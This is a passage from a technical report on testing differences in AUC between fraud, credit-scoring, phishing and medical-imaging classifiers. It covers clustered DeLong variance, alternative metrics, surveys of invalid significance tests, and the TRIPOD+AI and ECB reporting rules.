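The last problem affects all of these models. They are trained on SEC enforcement releases, so they learn which companies the SEC pursues, and these may differ from the companies that commit fraud. Gow points out that the sample contains no release directed at Enron, one of the best-known accounting frauds. The only related release concerns Citigroup's part in Enron's transactions. The authors ended their main test in 2008 because enforcement weakened from about 2009, which would have left more frauds labelled as honest accounts.

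### Measuring only the top of the list

The authors argued that NDCG@k is more useful to regulators than the AUC. The AUC rises when a model ranks a fraud at the 60th percentile instead of the 40th, although a regulator would not investigate a firm at either rank.

To calculate NDCG@k, the analyst adds 1/log₂(i + 1) for each fraud at rank i among the k highest-ranked firms. A fraud at rank 1 adds 1, one at rank 3 adds 0.5, and one at rank 59 adds 0.17. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. A model can therefore have more hits than another but a lower score, as RUSBoost did in the erratum, if its hits are further down the list or in years when a hit counts for less.

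The correction hardly changed the AUC but halved NDCG@k, which suggests that the leak mainly affected the top of the list. If six frauds fell from the top 1% to the 90th percentile, each would lose about 0.1 in placement value. In a sample of 134 to 300 frauds, the AUC would fall by only 0.002 to 0.004, but a regulator checking only the top 1% would miss six of the 16 frauds it could have found.

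NDCG@k is noisy because it depends on very few frauds. After the correction, the logistic regression led RUSBoost by 0.0036. Moving a single 2003 fraud from the bottom of RUSBoost's top 1% to third place would have put RUSBoost ahead.

The choice of k can also change which model performs better. In the dissertation, Walker ran several models on a different sample with a four-year gap. The table compares RUSBoost with a logistic regression that Walker re-estimated every year. It covers the 19 years for which both models have results.

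| Firms flagged each year | RUSBoost's hits | Logistic regression's hits |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (about 38 firms) | 13 | 26 |
| Top 10% (about 380 firms) | 174 | 162 |

A regulator with enough staff for 38 investigations would choose the logistic regression, while one that could screen 380 firms might slightly prefer RUSBoost. Walker also ranked firms using only their sales growth over the previous four years. Over the full 20 years, the top 10% on that list contained 175 frauds, almost as many as the best models found.

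Walker used signed-rank tests to compare the models' yearly results for 2003 to 2012 with those of Dechow's original regression. In the top 1%, no model was significantly better than the regression at the 0.05 level, and RUSBoost was significantly worse (p = 0.02), with no hits in ten years compared with the regression's six. However, the regression had an advantage because Dechow and colleagues had estimated it on data that overlapped with some of the test years.

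### Hand's objection and the H-measure

The statistician David Hand raised a different objection to the AUC in 2009. He started from the cost of mistakes. Let c be the cost of investigating an honest firm and 1 − c the cost of missing a fraud, so that the two add up to 1. If π₁ is the share of firms that are fraudulent and π₀ the share that are honest, the average cost of using threshold t is

c × π₀ × (share of honest firms flagged) + (1 − c) × π₁ × (share of frauds missed).

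A regulator that knew c, the relative cost of missing a fraud, would choose the threshold with the lowest overall cost. Since c is usually uncertain, Hand averaged this lowest cost over a range of values of c. He showed that the AUC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights on c that depend on the model's own scores. Two models can therefore have different weights, even though c does not depend on which model the regulator uses.

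Hand's H-measure uses the same weights for every model. It divides the model's average minimum loss by the average minimum loss of uninformative scores, then subtracts the result from 1, so 0 means the model is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

The choice of weights matters greatly when fraud is rare. Flagging a firm is worthwhile only if its probability of fraud exceeds c. Hand's original default centres the weights on c = 0.5, but only 4.5% of the firms in RUSBoost's published top 1% were fraudulent. For most values of c under this default, the policy with the lowest expected loss would be to investigate almost no firms, so all three models would have an H-measure close to zero.

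Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos later proposed a default weighting that peaks where c equals the fraud rate. At a fraud rate of 0.7%, missing a fraud at that peak costs about 140 times as much as investigating an honest firm. But the default also gives considerable weight to much higher values of c, so a regulator would do better to set the weights from its own costs.

Peter Flach and colleagues disputed Hand's objection in 2011. They argued that the inconsistency comes from assuming that the user always picks the best threshold for each cost. Without that assumption, the AUC can be read as an average cost on the same terms for every model. Its interpretation as a probability over pairs also involves no costs. DeLong's test is valid for comparing that probability whichever side is right, but it may not be what a regulator needs to know.

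### The area under the precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots the share of flagged firms that are fraudulent (precision) against the share of frauds caught (recall). The area under it is larger when a model ranks fewer honest firms among its top suspects. *Predicting accounting fraud using imbalanced ensemble learning classifiers* (Rahman and Zhu, 2023) reported both this area and the AUC for five methods on 33,544 Chinese firm-years.

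Unlike the AUC, precision depends on how common fraud is:

precision = π₁ × recall / [π₁ × recall + π₀ × (share of honest firms flagged)].

Walker gives the example of a model that catches 95% of frauds and flags 5% of honest firms. Its precision would be 95% if half of all firms were fraudulent, but 8.7% if 0.5% were. Because accounting fraud is rare, even a far better model than any in these studies would flag more honest firms than fraudulent ones.

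This dependence makes precision-recall areas hard to compare between years. A model with random scores has an expected area roughly equal to the fraud rate. In the 2015 data, that rate fell from 0.87% in 2003 to 0.02% in 2008, mostly because the SEC had not yet reported the later frauds. The area would fall too, even if the model ranked firms equally well in both years.

Precision-recall areas are not necessarily better at detecting a difference, either. In Beam's simulations they had an advantage when the models were good, but the accounting models have AUCs of only about 0.7, so the AUC may be the more sensitive measure here.

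### Intervals for the alternatives

DeLong's formula gives a standard error only for the AUC, but the other measures need confidence intervals just as much. An analyst can compute these with a paired bootstrap that resamples whole companies, keeping all of each company's years together. The analyst has to recompute the top 1% in each resample, because the cutoff depends on which companies were drawn.

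A rough calculation shows the uncertainty in the difference in hits. If the models shared two hits, RUSBoost's published lead of 7 has a 95% interval from −2 to 16. After the correction, its lead of 2 has an interval from about −5 to 9. Both intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats repeated firm-years as independent.

More recent studies have larger samples. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) compares machine-learning models with logistic regression on Chinese listed firms from 2007 to 2022. Its sample has 6,790 frauds in 48,746 firm-years, a rate of 14%, so the data probably cover a much wider range of violations than the SEC's releases. A 20% test set would contain about 1,360 frauds. At an AUC of 0.70, two models would differ significantly if their AUCs were at least 0.010 apart with a correlation of 0.8, or at least 0.016 apart with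 a correlation of 0.5.

Those thresholds also assume independent firm-years. The sample has about 3,000 firm-years per calendar year, so many firms must appear repeatedly. If each fraudulent firm contributed 2.3 nearly identical years to the test set, as in the average US case, the thresholds would rise to about 0.016 and 0.025.

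## Bank and phishing data: repeated customers and small gaps between models

A company's extra years usually add some information, but dividing the number of frauds by 2.3, as in the last example, assumes they add none. A clustered version of DeLong's variance uses the scores to estimate how much they add. Banks often need this version because one customer, card or merchant can supply many rows of a test set.

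### How much one busy card can matter

Suppose a test set has 98 frauds. Seventy-eight cards have one fraudulent payment each, and a single stolen card has the other 20. A model that misses the thief's first payment will probably miss the similar ones that follow. If all 20 have the same placement value, the test set is only as informative as one with

98²/(78 × 1² + 20²) = 20

independent frauds, and the true standard error is 2.2 times the one from DeLong's ordinary formula. If the 98 frauds came instead from 49 cards with two identical payments each, they would be worth 49 independent frauds. One heavily used card therefore does more harm than many cards with a repeat.

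Repeated legitimate transactions matter much less. Even if the 56,863 legitimate transactions came from only 5,000 equally active customers, and each customer's transactions were identical, they would add less than 1% to the variance that the 98 frauds produce at an AUC of 0.95.

### Adding up each customer's influence

Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to clustered data in 1997, in *Nonparametric analysis of clustered ROC curve data*. Burakov (2026), in *EventGPT*, gives a compact form of the calculation. Each row has an influence on the AUC:

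influence = (placement value − AUC)/(number of rows in its class).

Let Sᵢ be the sum of the influences of customer i's rows, positives and negatives together. With C customers,

Var(AUC) = C/(C − 1) × (S₁² + … + S_C²).

The error in an AUC is approximately the sum of all the rows' influences, or equivalently of the customers' totals. Customers are independent of one another, so the variance of the error is approximately the sum of the variances of their totals. This holds however one customer's rows depend on each other. If those rows are independent, the products of their influences average out to zero and the result is close to DeLong's.

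To compare two models, the analyst replaces the placement value with the difference between the models' placement values, and the AUC with the difference between their AUCs. The table shows this calculation for the earlier nine-transaction example, where model A's AUC was 0.05 higher, on the assumption that the transactions came from five customers.

| Customer | Transactions | Influences on the gap | Sum | Square |
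|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud 3, legitimate 3 | 0.0875, 0.0900 | 0.1775 | 0.0315 |
| 2 | Fraud 2, legitimate 2 | −0.0625, −0.0600 | −0.1225 | 0.0150 |
| 3 | Fraud 1, fraud 4 | −0.0125, −0.0125 | −0.0250 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | Legitimate 1, legitimate 4 | 0.0400, −0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | Legitimate 5 | −0.0600 | −0.0600 | 0.0036 |

The squares add up to 0.0516. Multiplying by 5/4 gives a variance of 0.0645 and a standard error of 0.254. If the nine transactions had come from nine customers, the same formula would have given a standard error of 0.180. Customers 1 and 2 cause most of the increase, because both of customer 1's transactions favour model A and both of customer 2's favour model B.

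Clustering can also lower a standard error. If a model gives high scores to all of one customer's transactions, the frauds among them raise the AUC and the legitimate payments lower it, so the two effects partly cancel.

Obuchowski's original version keeps this effect in a separate term for customers who have both positive and negative rows. The function *doAUCcluster* in the R package mitoticFigureCounts implements this version. It adds separate terms for the positives, the negatives and the products between them. Expanding the squares in Burakov's formula gives the same three terms, apart from small-sample corrections.

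Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* reproduces Obuchowski's example comparing two readers of scans showing 65 arteries in 36 patients. The readers' AUCs differed by 0.0014, with a standard error of 0.0066 (p = 0.83). Fourteen patients had one diseased and one healthy artery, and leaving out the term for such pairs would have lowered the standard error to 0.0061. The conclusion here would be the same, but in Obuchowski's simulations, tests that ignore the correlation within patients rejected a true null hypothesis too often.

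A bootstrap that resamples customers, keeping all of each customer's rows together, serves the same purpose. Medical imaging studies often resample patients in this way, as in *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) and *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026). Resampling single rows would ignore which rows belong to the same customer and give roughly the ordinary, unclustered standard error.

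Both methods need a reasonably large number of customers, none of whom dominates the total. They also need the right cluster. If a gang tests 200 stolen card numbers at one online shop, the cards look like separate customers but the frauds are close copies of one another, so the analyst should group them by shop or by attack.

Adjusting for clustering does not fix DeLong's test for nested models that are fitted and tested on the same data. Michael proposes a test for that case in *Using clustered data to test for a difference in AUCs*. It applies to linear discriminant analysis, which combines the predictors into a weighted sum. If the predictors' distribution is elliptical (a family that includes the normal), a new predictor raises the AUC exactly when it moves the averages of the two classes further apart, relative to the classes' spread. This change in separation is simpler to test, and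 Michael extends the test for it to repeated measurements, including those from patients who change from healthy to diseased during a study.

These methods don't change the AUC itself, which still compares rows from different customers. A model that gave each customer one fixed score could have a high AUC if some customers attract far more fraud than others, but it would be useless for deciding which of a customer's payments to block.

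### Rare purchases in a bank's data

Burakov's study applied the clustered formula to data from real bank customers. It tested EventGPT, a neural network trained to predict the next event in a customer's history of transactions and locations. A regression then uses the network's summary of that history to predict whether the customer will take up each of four bank products in the next month.

These targets are as rare as fraud, although they are not fraud. The main test set had 243,936 rows, with one row per customer per month for 12 months. The four products had 1,072, 132, 934 and 634 positives. Burakov mostly reports the average of the four AUCs.

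To check the formula, Burakov simulated data with 12 correlated rows per customer:

| Method | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|
| Clustered by customer | 0.0129 |
| Bootstrap over customers | 0.0132 |
| Ordinary DeLong formula | 0.0102 |

The ordinary standard error is 21% smaller than the clustered one. If the standard error for a comparison of two models were also 21% too small, a test at the 0.05 level would produce a significant result for equally good models about 12% of the time.

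The main comparison was with CatBoost, a program for boosted decision trees, trained on 114 features that Burakov built by hand from the same histories. The table shows two results from the first test fold and the first of two training seeds. The standard errors are calculated from the widths of the intervals.

| Compared with the hand-built features | Gap in average AUC | 95% interval | Standard error | p-value |
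|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventGPT plus account attributes and event counts | −0.006 | −0.015 to 0.003 | 0.0046 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble of that model and the hand-built features | +0.014 | 0.010 to 0.019 | 0.0023 | below 0.001 |

Burakov repeated the comparison with each of the five folds as the test set. EventGPT with the added inputs trailed by 0.004 on average, and the difference was not significant on any fold. The ensemble, which averages the two models' rankings, led by 0.014 to 0.017 and was significantly better on all five.

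The ensemble's gain is more than twice as large as the deficit, and it also has a smaller standard error. Half of the ensemble's ranking comes from the hand-built features, so its AUC rises and falls with theirs from sample to sample. On this test set, a lead of about 0.0045 would have been significant for the ensemble, compared with a gap of 0.009 for the separate model. The fraud team's difference of 0.005 would therefore be significant for the ensemble but not for the separate model, even with the same customers and the same number of positives.

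The two approaches may still differ even though none of the five results was significant. EventGPT trailed on every fold. If the gap on each fold had a standard error of 0.0046 and the folds were independent, the average gap would have a standard error of about 0.002, and an average gap of 0.004 would be borderline significant. But the training sets overlap, so this calculation probably overstates the evidence.

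The ensemble result has a different weakness, because averaging in almost any second model can raise an AUC. Burakov tested this with an ensemble built from the account attributes and event counts alone, which gained 0.001 to 0.008. EventGPT added a further 0.007 to 0.016, and this gain was significant for every fold and seed (p below 0.01).

Averaging the four targets also hides that one product, with only 132 positives, accounts for about two-thirds of the variance of the average AUC by Hanley and McNeil's formula. Burakov found that training on a different sample of rows could change that product's AUC by up to 0.07 and the average by up to 0.02. The standard errors do not include this variation. The variation matters less for the ensemble comparison, because both sides used the same fitted hand-built model.

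### Credit scoring and phishing through QR codes

Two other 2026 studies used DeLong's test in its ordinary form. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) added a boosted-tree correction to a logistic regression and compared this hybrid with the regression alone and with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. *QRNet* (Harb, Trad and Chehab, 2026) trained a neural network to recognize malicious QR codes from the image, without decoding the link, and compared it with XGBoost and with YOLO, an image-recognition network.

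| Test data | Positives | Comparison | AUC gap | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese card holders | about 1,300 | Hybrid − regression | 0.057 | 0.048 to 0.066 | below 0.001 |
| Taiwanese card holders | about 1,300 | Hybrid − XGBoost | 0.001 | −0.004 to 0.006 | 0.74 |
| East African survey | 662 | Hybrid − regression | 0.015 | 0.011 to 0.020 | below 0.001 |
| East African survey | 662 | Hybrid − XGBoost | −0.004 | −0.009 to 0.001 | 0.16 |
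| QR codes, full data | about 12,900 | QRNet − XGBoost | 0.014 | 0.012 to 0.016 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| QR codes, smaller set | 15,000 | QRNet − YOLO | 0.022 | 0.019 to 0.024 | 1 × 10⁻⁷¹ |

Some of these figures are reconstructions. The number of Taiwanese positives is calculated by assuming that the test set was 20% of the data, as it was for the survey. The QR-code intervals are calculated from the gaps and z statistics. Harb and colleagues describe a full test set of 150,861 images, but their counts of disagreements between QRNet and XGBoost imply that the paired test used only about 22,500 images, of which about 12,900 would be malicious.

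Kanziga and colleagues report one-sided p-values, which test only whether the hybrid is better. They describe the hybrid and XGBoost as matching on the survey data, where p = 0.92. A one-sided value that high means the hybrid did worse, and the two-sided value is 0.16. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.008 to 0.000, so the hybrid would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 but not 0.005.

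Their design largely meets the test's assumptions. Each row is a different card holder or survey respondent, and the researchers tuned the models without using the test set. Household surveys often interview several people in the same area, so the respondents may not be fully independent, and the listed variables do not identify the area. The survey's label is bank account ownership, not loan default, so its results are weak evidence of which model would predict default better.

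A subgroup result from the same survey is much less certain. Among 1,559 respondents with little education, phone access or formal work, the hybrid's AUC was 0.840 and the regression's was 0.782. The study reports that this gain of 0.058 is four times the gain in the full sample, but gives no confidence interval for it. Only about 37 people in the subgroup had bank accounts. Based on the separate confidence intervals for the two AUCs, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.12 if their correlation were 0.5 and about 0.015 if it were 0.8.

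The QR-code study has thousands of positives and tiny p-values, but its images may not be independent. They encode web addresses from public lists, and one phishing campaign can produce many similar addresses. Harb and colleagues split the images at random and don't mention grouping them by campaign or website.

Repeated campaigns alone are unlikely to explain the lead over XGBoost. The variance would have to be 54 times larger for z to fall from 14.40 to 1.96, as if the 22,500 images amounted to only about 420 independent ones. But a clustered variance would not correct for near-copies of test images in the training data, which could favour whichever model memorizes better.

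Harb and colleagues also tested QRNet on 200,000 images from another dataset without retraining and measured an AUC of 0.980. This is better evidence that QRNet works beyond its original data, but they did not report XGBoost's AUC on those images, so the size of QRNet's lead there is unknown.

### What one held-out period cannot show

Fraudsters change their methods, partly in response to the bank's defences. A confidence interval computed from one month of transactions therefore describes only that month's mix of fraud, however large the sample.

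The AUC gap observed in one month is the sum of three parts: the long-run average gap, that month's departure from the average, and sampling error. DeLong's standard error covers only the sampling error. Suppose that standard error is 0.002, and the true gap varies between months with a standard deviation of 0.006. A lead of 0.005 in one month is then significant (p = 0.01). But as an estimate of the long-run lead, it has a standard error of √(0.002² + 0.006²) = 0.0063, and its 95% interval runs from −0.007 to 0.017. If the lead averaged 0.005 over 12 such months, and the months varied independently, the interval would be about 0.001 to 0.009.

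Separate monthly results can also reveal a trend. If model B's lead in AUC over six months were 0.012, 0.009, 0.006, 0.002, −0.001 and −0.004, the average would be 0.004. With enough frauds, a pooled test would find B significantly better, even though it had fallen behind in the last two months.

A single month badly distorted one comparison in Burakov's data. One of the other targets was churn, defined as a month without transactions. The transaction records ended in December 2022, so 99.1% of the rows for January 2023 counted as churn, compared with 13% to 20% in other months. One version of EventGPT could infer the date from the length of a customer's history. Its AUC was 0.910 with January included, compared with 0.830 for another version, but both had an AUC of 0.93 without January. Because the test set contained tens of thousands of churn cases, the false lead of 0.08 would have been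 highly significant under DeLong's test.

The product targets changed too, with take-up of the first product falling from 0.56% of rows to 0.16% within a year. Burakov split the data by customer, so the training and test sets covered the same months. Pretraining only on transactions from before February 2022 lowered the average AUC from 0.793 to 0.789. However, the regression that made the final predictions was still trained on the same months as the test set, so this check did not measure how the whole system would perform on later data.

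Late labels cause a different problem. Customers may take weeks to report a fraud, and until then the bank's records show it as legitimate. Suppose 200 of 100,000 transactions are fraudulent and customers have reported half of them. The other 100 make up 0.1% of the apparent negatives. If they resemble the reported frauds, a comparison between the two is a coin toss, and the measured AUC is

0.999 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.9495

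instead of 0.95. The bias is negligible, but having half as many known frauds makes the standard error 41% larger. Measured precision suffers far more, since about half of the frauds that the model flags would count as false alarms.

However, the unreported frauds may not resemble the reported ones. Customers notice a large unfamiliar purchase quickly, while a fraudulent account in someone else's name can go undetected for months. If model B is better at finding the frauds that are reported late, an early test will understate its lead or even show model A ahead.

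A fraud team can deal with both problems by freezing the two models, scoring each later month with them, and calculating each month's gap after the same waiting period, which should be long enough for most frauds to surface. As the accounting-fraud dispute showed, the team also has to train each model only on labels the team would have had at the time. If the team retrains the models every month, it should repeat the whole procedure from several starting dates.

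Many customers will appear in more than one month, so the monthly gaps are not independent. To calculate the sampling error of the average gap, the team can divide each row's influence by the number of months, then add up the results for each customer across all months. The team can use the spread of the monthly gaps to estimate how much the lead itself changes, but needs many months of data to do this well.

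## Surveys of published comparisons and what reporting rules ask

The bank, credit-scoring and phishing studies in the previous section all tested their AUC differences. But many published model comparisons include no test, and a survey of biomedical research found that the tests researchers do run are often invalid.

### Biomedical studies that use cross-validation

Alongside their simulations, Zeng and colleagues surveyed published studies to find out how often researchers ignore fold dependence. They searched PubMed, a medical research database, for articles from June 2020 to June 2025 that mentioned cross-validation and used a term such as "outperform" or "benchmark". They included only journals with an impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations per recent article) of at least 15, reasoning that a mistake common in the most selective journals is probably just as common elsewhere.

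| Studies that remained | Number | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the search | 2,400 | |
| Compared at least two models on the same test data | 1,875 | 525 made no such comparison |
| Clearly reported a test or confidence interval for the comparison | 867 | 1,008 did not |
| Clearly based it on results from cross-validation folds | 265 | 602 used other results or described the procedure too vaguely |
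| Used a test that the researchers could check for fold dependence | 210 | 54 gave only intervals, and one used a test that was invalid for another reason |

Of the 1,875 studies that compared models, 1,008 (54%) had no clear test or interval. Among the final 210 studies, 204 (97%) used a test that treats folds as independent, most often the paired t-test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Of the other six, four used the corrected resampled t-test, one used the 5×2 t-test, and one used a version of the empirical test of differences.

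The 204 studies are only 11% of the 1,875, so the survey does not show that 97% of all comparisons are invalid. A study that correctly applied DeLong's test to two frozen models on a held-out test set would have been among the 602 excluded.

The 54% may be slightly too high. A language model first screened the studies, and the researchers then read all 1,197 in which it had found a test or interval, but not all of those it had rejected. In a check of 50 studies, the model had missed one. If it missed 2% of all the studies, the true figure would be about 52%.

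Zeng and colleagues found no sign that the problem was less common in recent years, in higher-impact journals, in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared data and code. They concluded that researchers don't know about fold dependence, and admitted making the same mistake in their earlier work. However, the survey found only six valid tests among 210 studies, so it could have detected only large differences between groups.

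They also warned that an invalid test does not make a finding false. Dependence between folds makes the standard error too small, but it does not bias the estimated difference between two models. A large enough difference will still be significant after a correction. With ten folds, the corrected resampled t-test has a standard error 1.45 times the ordinary one. An ordinary t of 5.0 then falls to 3.4, which is still significant (p = 0.007), but a t of 2.5 falls to 1.7 and is no longer significant (p rises from 0.03 to 0.12).

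### Medical-imaging papers that claim a better method

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, studied 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, 126 on image classification and 221 on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour). More than 80% claimed that their new method was the best and put its score in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. In the classification papers, the median lead over the next-best method was 0.01 in accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images.

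The researchers then estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. They could do this for 43 classification papers that gave the size of a separate test set and the accuracy of at least two methods, and they selected these papers regardless of whether they included a significance test. The probability was above 5% in 86% of the papers and above 30% in 58%.

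The calculation divides the test images into four groups: those that both methods classify correctly, those that only method A gets right, those that only method B gets right, and those that both get wrong. Method A is more accurate if the share of images that only A gets right is larger than the share that only B gets right. The researchers start from a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four groups' shares as equally likely, and update it with the counts. They draw many combinations from the resulting distribution and count how often B is at least as accurate as A.

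The papers seldom included the number of images both methods had classified correctly, so the researchers had to assume a value. They ran five neural networks on 12 other imaging tasks and found that two networks were both right on a median of 67% of images. The middle half of the values ran from 47% to 83%.

This assumption can change the answer for a single paper. The table shows the formula's results for two methods with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.79 on 500 images.

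| Both methods right | Only A right | Only B right | Probability that B is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (the minimum possible) | 105 images | 100 images | 0.36 |
| 67% | 65 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 78% | 10 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 79% (the maximum possible) | 5 | 0 | 0.02 |

Two very accurate methods must both be right on more than 67% of images. If their accuracies are 0.90 and 0.89, for example, they must both be right on at least 79%. In such cases the researchers replaced 67% with the lowest possible value, here 79%, which implies that the two methods never misclassify the same image. Real models usually misclassify some of the same images, so this overstates their disagreement. In a test set of 500 images, using 79% gives a probability of 0.31. If both methods were wrong on the same 8% of images, the probability would be 0.16, still well above 5%. The researchers repeated their analysis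 with 47% and 83% in place of 67% and reached the same overall conclusion.

With a flat prior, the probability of a false claim is close to a one-sided p-value, so a value above 5% means roughly that a one-sided test would not have been significant. The probability can't exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method did better on the test set. Most of the papers therefore had too little evidence for their claims, but the 86% is not the share of claims that are false, and many of the claims may be true.

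Christodoulou and colleagues used accuracy because 72% of the classification papers reported it, compared with 55% for AUC. Their percentages therefore do not apply directly to AUC comparisons, which depend on how far each case moves in the ranking. Accuracy is also a poor measure when positives are as rare as fraud. But sample size affects both measures similarly. They calculated that a lead of 0.01 in accuracy would need a test set at least eight times the median size. For the methods in the table, with 67% agreement, the same lead would need about 6,800 images.

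### A benchmark that did run DeLong's test

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine classifiers that detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. Eight were networks pretrained on other images, and the ninth was a small network trained from scratch. On 618 test images, DeLong's test found no significant difference between most pairs of the pretrained networks. The tests covered one training run of each network, and the paper does not report how many of the 28 pairs differed significantly.

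The paper is also inconsistent about how much the networks' AUCs differed. The text gives the range of the eight AUCs as 0.026, but in the results table they run from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081. Two networks trail the other six by at least 0.037, a gap that should be significant with 618 images by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The finding is more plausible for the six leading networks, whose AUCs lie between 0.946 and 0.974.

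Other choices mattered as much as the choice of network. Retraining all of a pretrained network's layers, instead of only the last one, changed its AUC by 0.044 on average. Vangala and colleagues trained another model using only properties of the image files, such as their size and dimensions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of positives and negatives it classified correctly) was 0.992 in cross-validation on the training images but 0.496 on the official test set, about the same as guessing.

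*Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) reports similar noise in prize competitions. It examines eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle, which scores every entry on two separate test sets. In five of the eight, scores shifted between the test sets by more than the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10%.

### Fraud and credit scoring

There seems to be no comparable survey of fraud-detection or credit-scoring papers. The closest work is *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review and benchmark that compares 33 methods of predicting default on 14 datasets. It does not count how many earlier papers ran a significance test. With 33 methods and only 14 datasets, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 14 places to be significantly different under Nemenyi's test. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison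 with only the best method of each type and a standard linear model. They call this second comparison exploratory because they chose the best methods using the same data.

Individual credit-scoring papers vary widely in how they test AUC differences. Kanziga and colleagues backed up their DeLong p-values with intervals from 2,000 paired bootstrap samples. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) named DeLong's test as the right one but could not apply it, because the original experiment had not kept the two models' scores. It instead showed how the result would change with the assumed correlation between the AUCs. Saving each test case's label, customer number and two scores would have made the test possible.

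Fold dependence and small samples cause the same problems in fraud detection as in medicine, but the percentages from the medical surveys may not apply to fraud studies. A fraud study that tests frozen models on one later month avoids fold dependence, and no survey shows how many do this. Fraud test sets also have far more transactions than the median of 500 images, though not always more positives. A 20% test split of the European card data has 98 positives, fewer than the pneumonia test set's total of about 386.

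Computer-science papers may be a better guide to fraud research than medical journals. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a survey of 410 popular Association for Computing Machinery papers, 15% of which used a statistical test. The survey was not specific to fraud or to AUCs.

### What TRIPOD+AI asks of medical researchers

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or evaluate a medical prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, drew it up after two rounds of surveys with researchers, doctors, editors and others. Several items bear on comparisons between models. Authors should:

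- justify the sample size for both development and evaluation;
- report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis;
- name the measures they use to evaluate models and, if relevant, to compare them;
- give confidence intervals with their estimates of performance;
- describe how performance varies between clusters such as hospitals;
- discuss statistical uncertainty among the study's limitations.

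The checklist has no item specifically for a confidence interval or test of the difference between two models. A paper could follow it by reporting each model's AUC with its own interval, which is not enough to judge a paired difference. Collins and colleagues describe the checklist as minimum reporting recommendations and do not prescribe how researchers should evaluate a model. It is written for healthcare, but a fraud team can also use it.

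Zeng and colleagues give more specific recommendations for cross-validation: report the number of folds and repetitions, the name of the test, whether it is one- or two-sided, and how many values went into it. If a study repeats 5-fold cross-validation 100 times, for example, the input could be 500 fold results or 100 averages, and the corrected resampled t-test is not valid for the averages. Authors who use a bootstrap should also say what they resampled.

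### What the European Central Bank asks of banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's large banks, many of which use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), which cover credit risk and not fraud, include a test of whether such a model still ranks borrowers as well as it did during development.

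The bank calculates the model's AUC on the past year's customers, with defaults as the positives, and compares it with the AUC from the model's first validation:

S = (initial AUC − current AUC)/s.

Here s is the standard error of the current AUC, which the bank calculates from placement values with DeLong's formula for a single model. The test is one-sided, so only a fall in AUC can be significant. The bank uses rating grades instead of raw scores, so customers in the same grade count as ties.

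The ECB's test compares one model in two periods, and its formula has no covariance term, unlike DeLong's test for two correlated AUCs. It also treats the initial AUC as exact, although that too was estimated from a finite sample. Suppose the AUC was 0.80 at development and is 0.76 now, each with a standard error of 0.02. The ECB's statistic is 2.0, which gives p = 0.02. If the two samples are independent and the error in both AUCs is included, the standard error of the difference is 0.028 and p = 0.08. With equal standard errors, the ECB's one-sided test at the 0.05 level would indicate a decline about 12% of the time when there was none. The ECB also asks for the variance of the initial AUC, so a supervisor can make this correction.

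Some loan portfolios have very few defaults in a year. In the simulations of *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), 95% intervals for the AUC contained the true value too rarely with 15 or fewer defaults. The ECB lets banks with few defaults combine three years of data. To make the years comparable, the bank replaces each customer's rating with the share of that year's customers who have the same rating or a worse one.

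In the combined data, a customer who appears in all three years counts as three separate cases. This probably does little harm, because the sample for each year starts with customers who are not in default. Most of the repeated rows are therefore negatives, which add little to the variance when defaults are rare.

The instructions are not themselves legally binding, but according to an ECB letter to banks, individual supervisory decisions make the reporting mandatory. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) show that banks still had to file standardized results for these models five years later.

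| | TRIPOD+AI | ECB instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Medical prediction models | Banks' own credit-risk models |
| Number of positives | Yes, for each analysis | Yes, as the number of defaults |
| Uncertainty of each AUC | Confidence interval | Variance |
| Test of a difference in AUC | None specified | One-sided, current against initial AUC |
| Comparison of two rival models | Only the measures used | Not part of this test |

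### What a gap of 0.005 means for alerts and losses

A fraud team could not use either set of rules to work out how much money a better AUC saves. That depends on which frauds move up the ranking and whether they move far enough for someone to review them.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 transactions in a month, 200 of them fraudulent, and its staff can review the 1,000 with the highest scores. Model A ranks 80 frauds above 99.5% of legitimate transactions, 100 above 98.5% and the other 20 above 59.5%. Its AUC is the average of these placement values over the 200 frauds, 0.950. The 1,000 transactions reviewed contain the 80 top-ranked frauds and 920 false alarms.

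For model B to have an AUC of 0.955, the placement values of the 200 frauds must rise by a total of 200 × 0.005 = 1. The table shows four ways this could happen. Each fraud costs $400 if nobody reviews it, except in the last row, where the amounts vary.

| How model B differs from model A | Frauds caught | False alarms | Change in losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 frauds rise from 98.5% to 99.5% | 180 | 820 | +$40,000 |
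| The 20 lowest-ranked frauds rise by 5 percentage points | 80 | 920 | $0 |
| The 20 lowest-ranked frauds rise by 7 points, and 40 others fall from 99.5% to 98.5% | 40 | 960 | −$16,000 |
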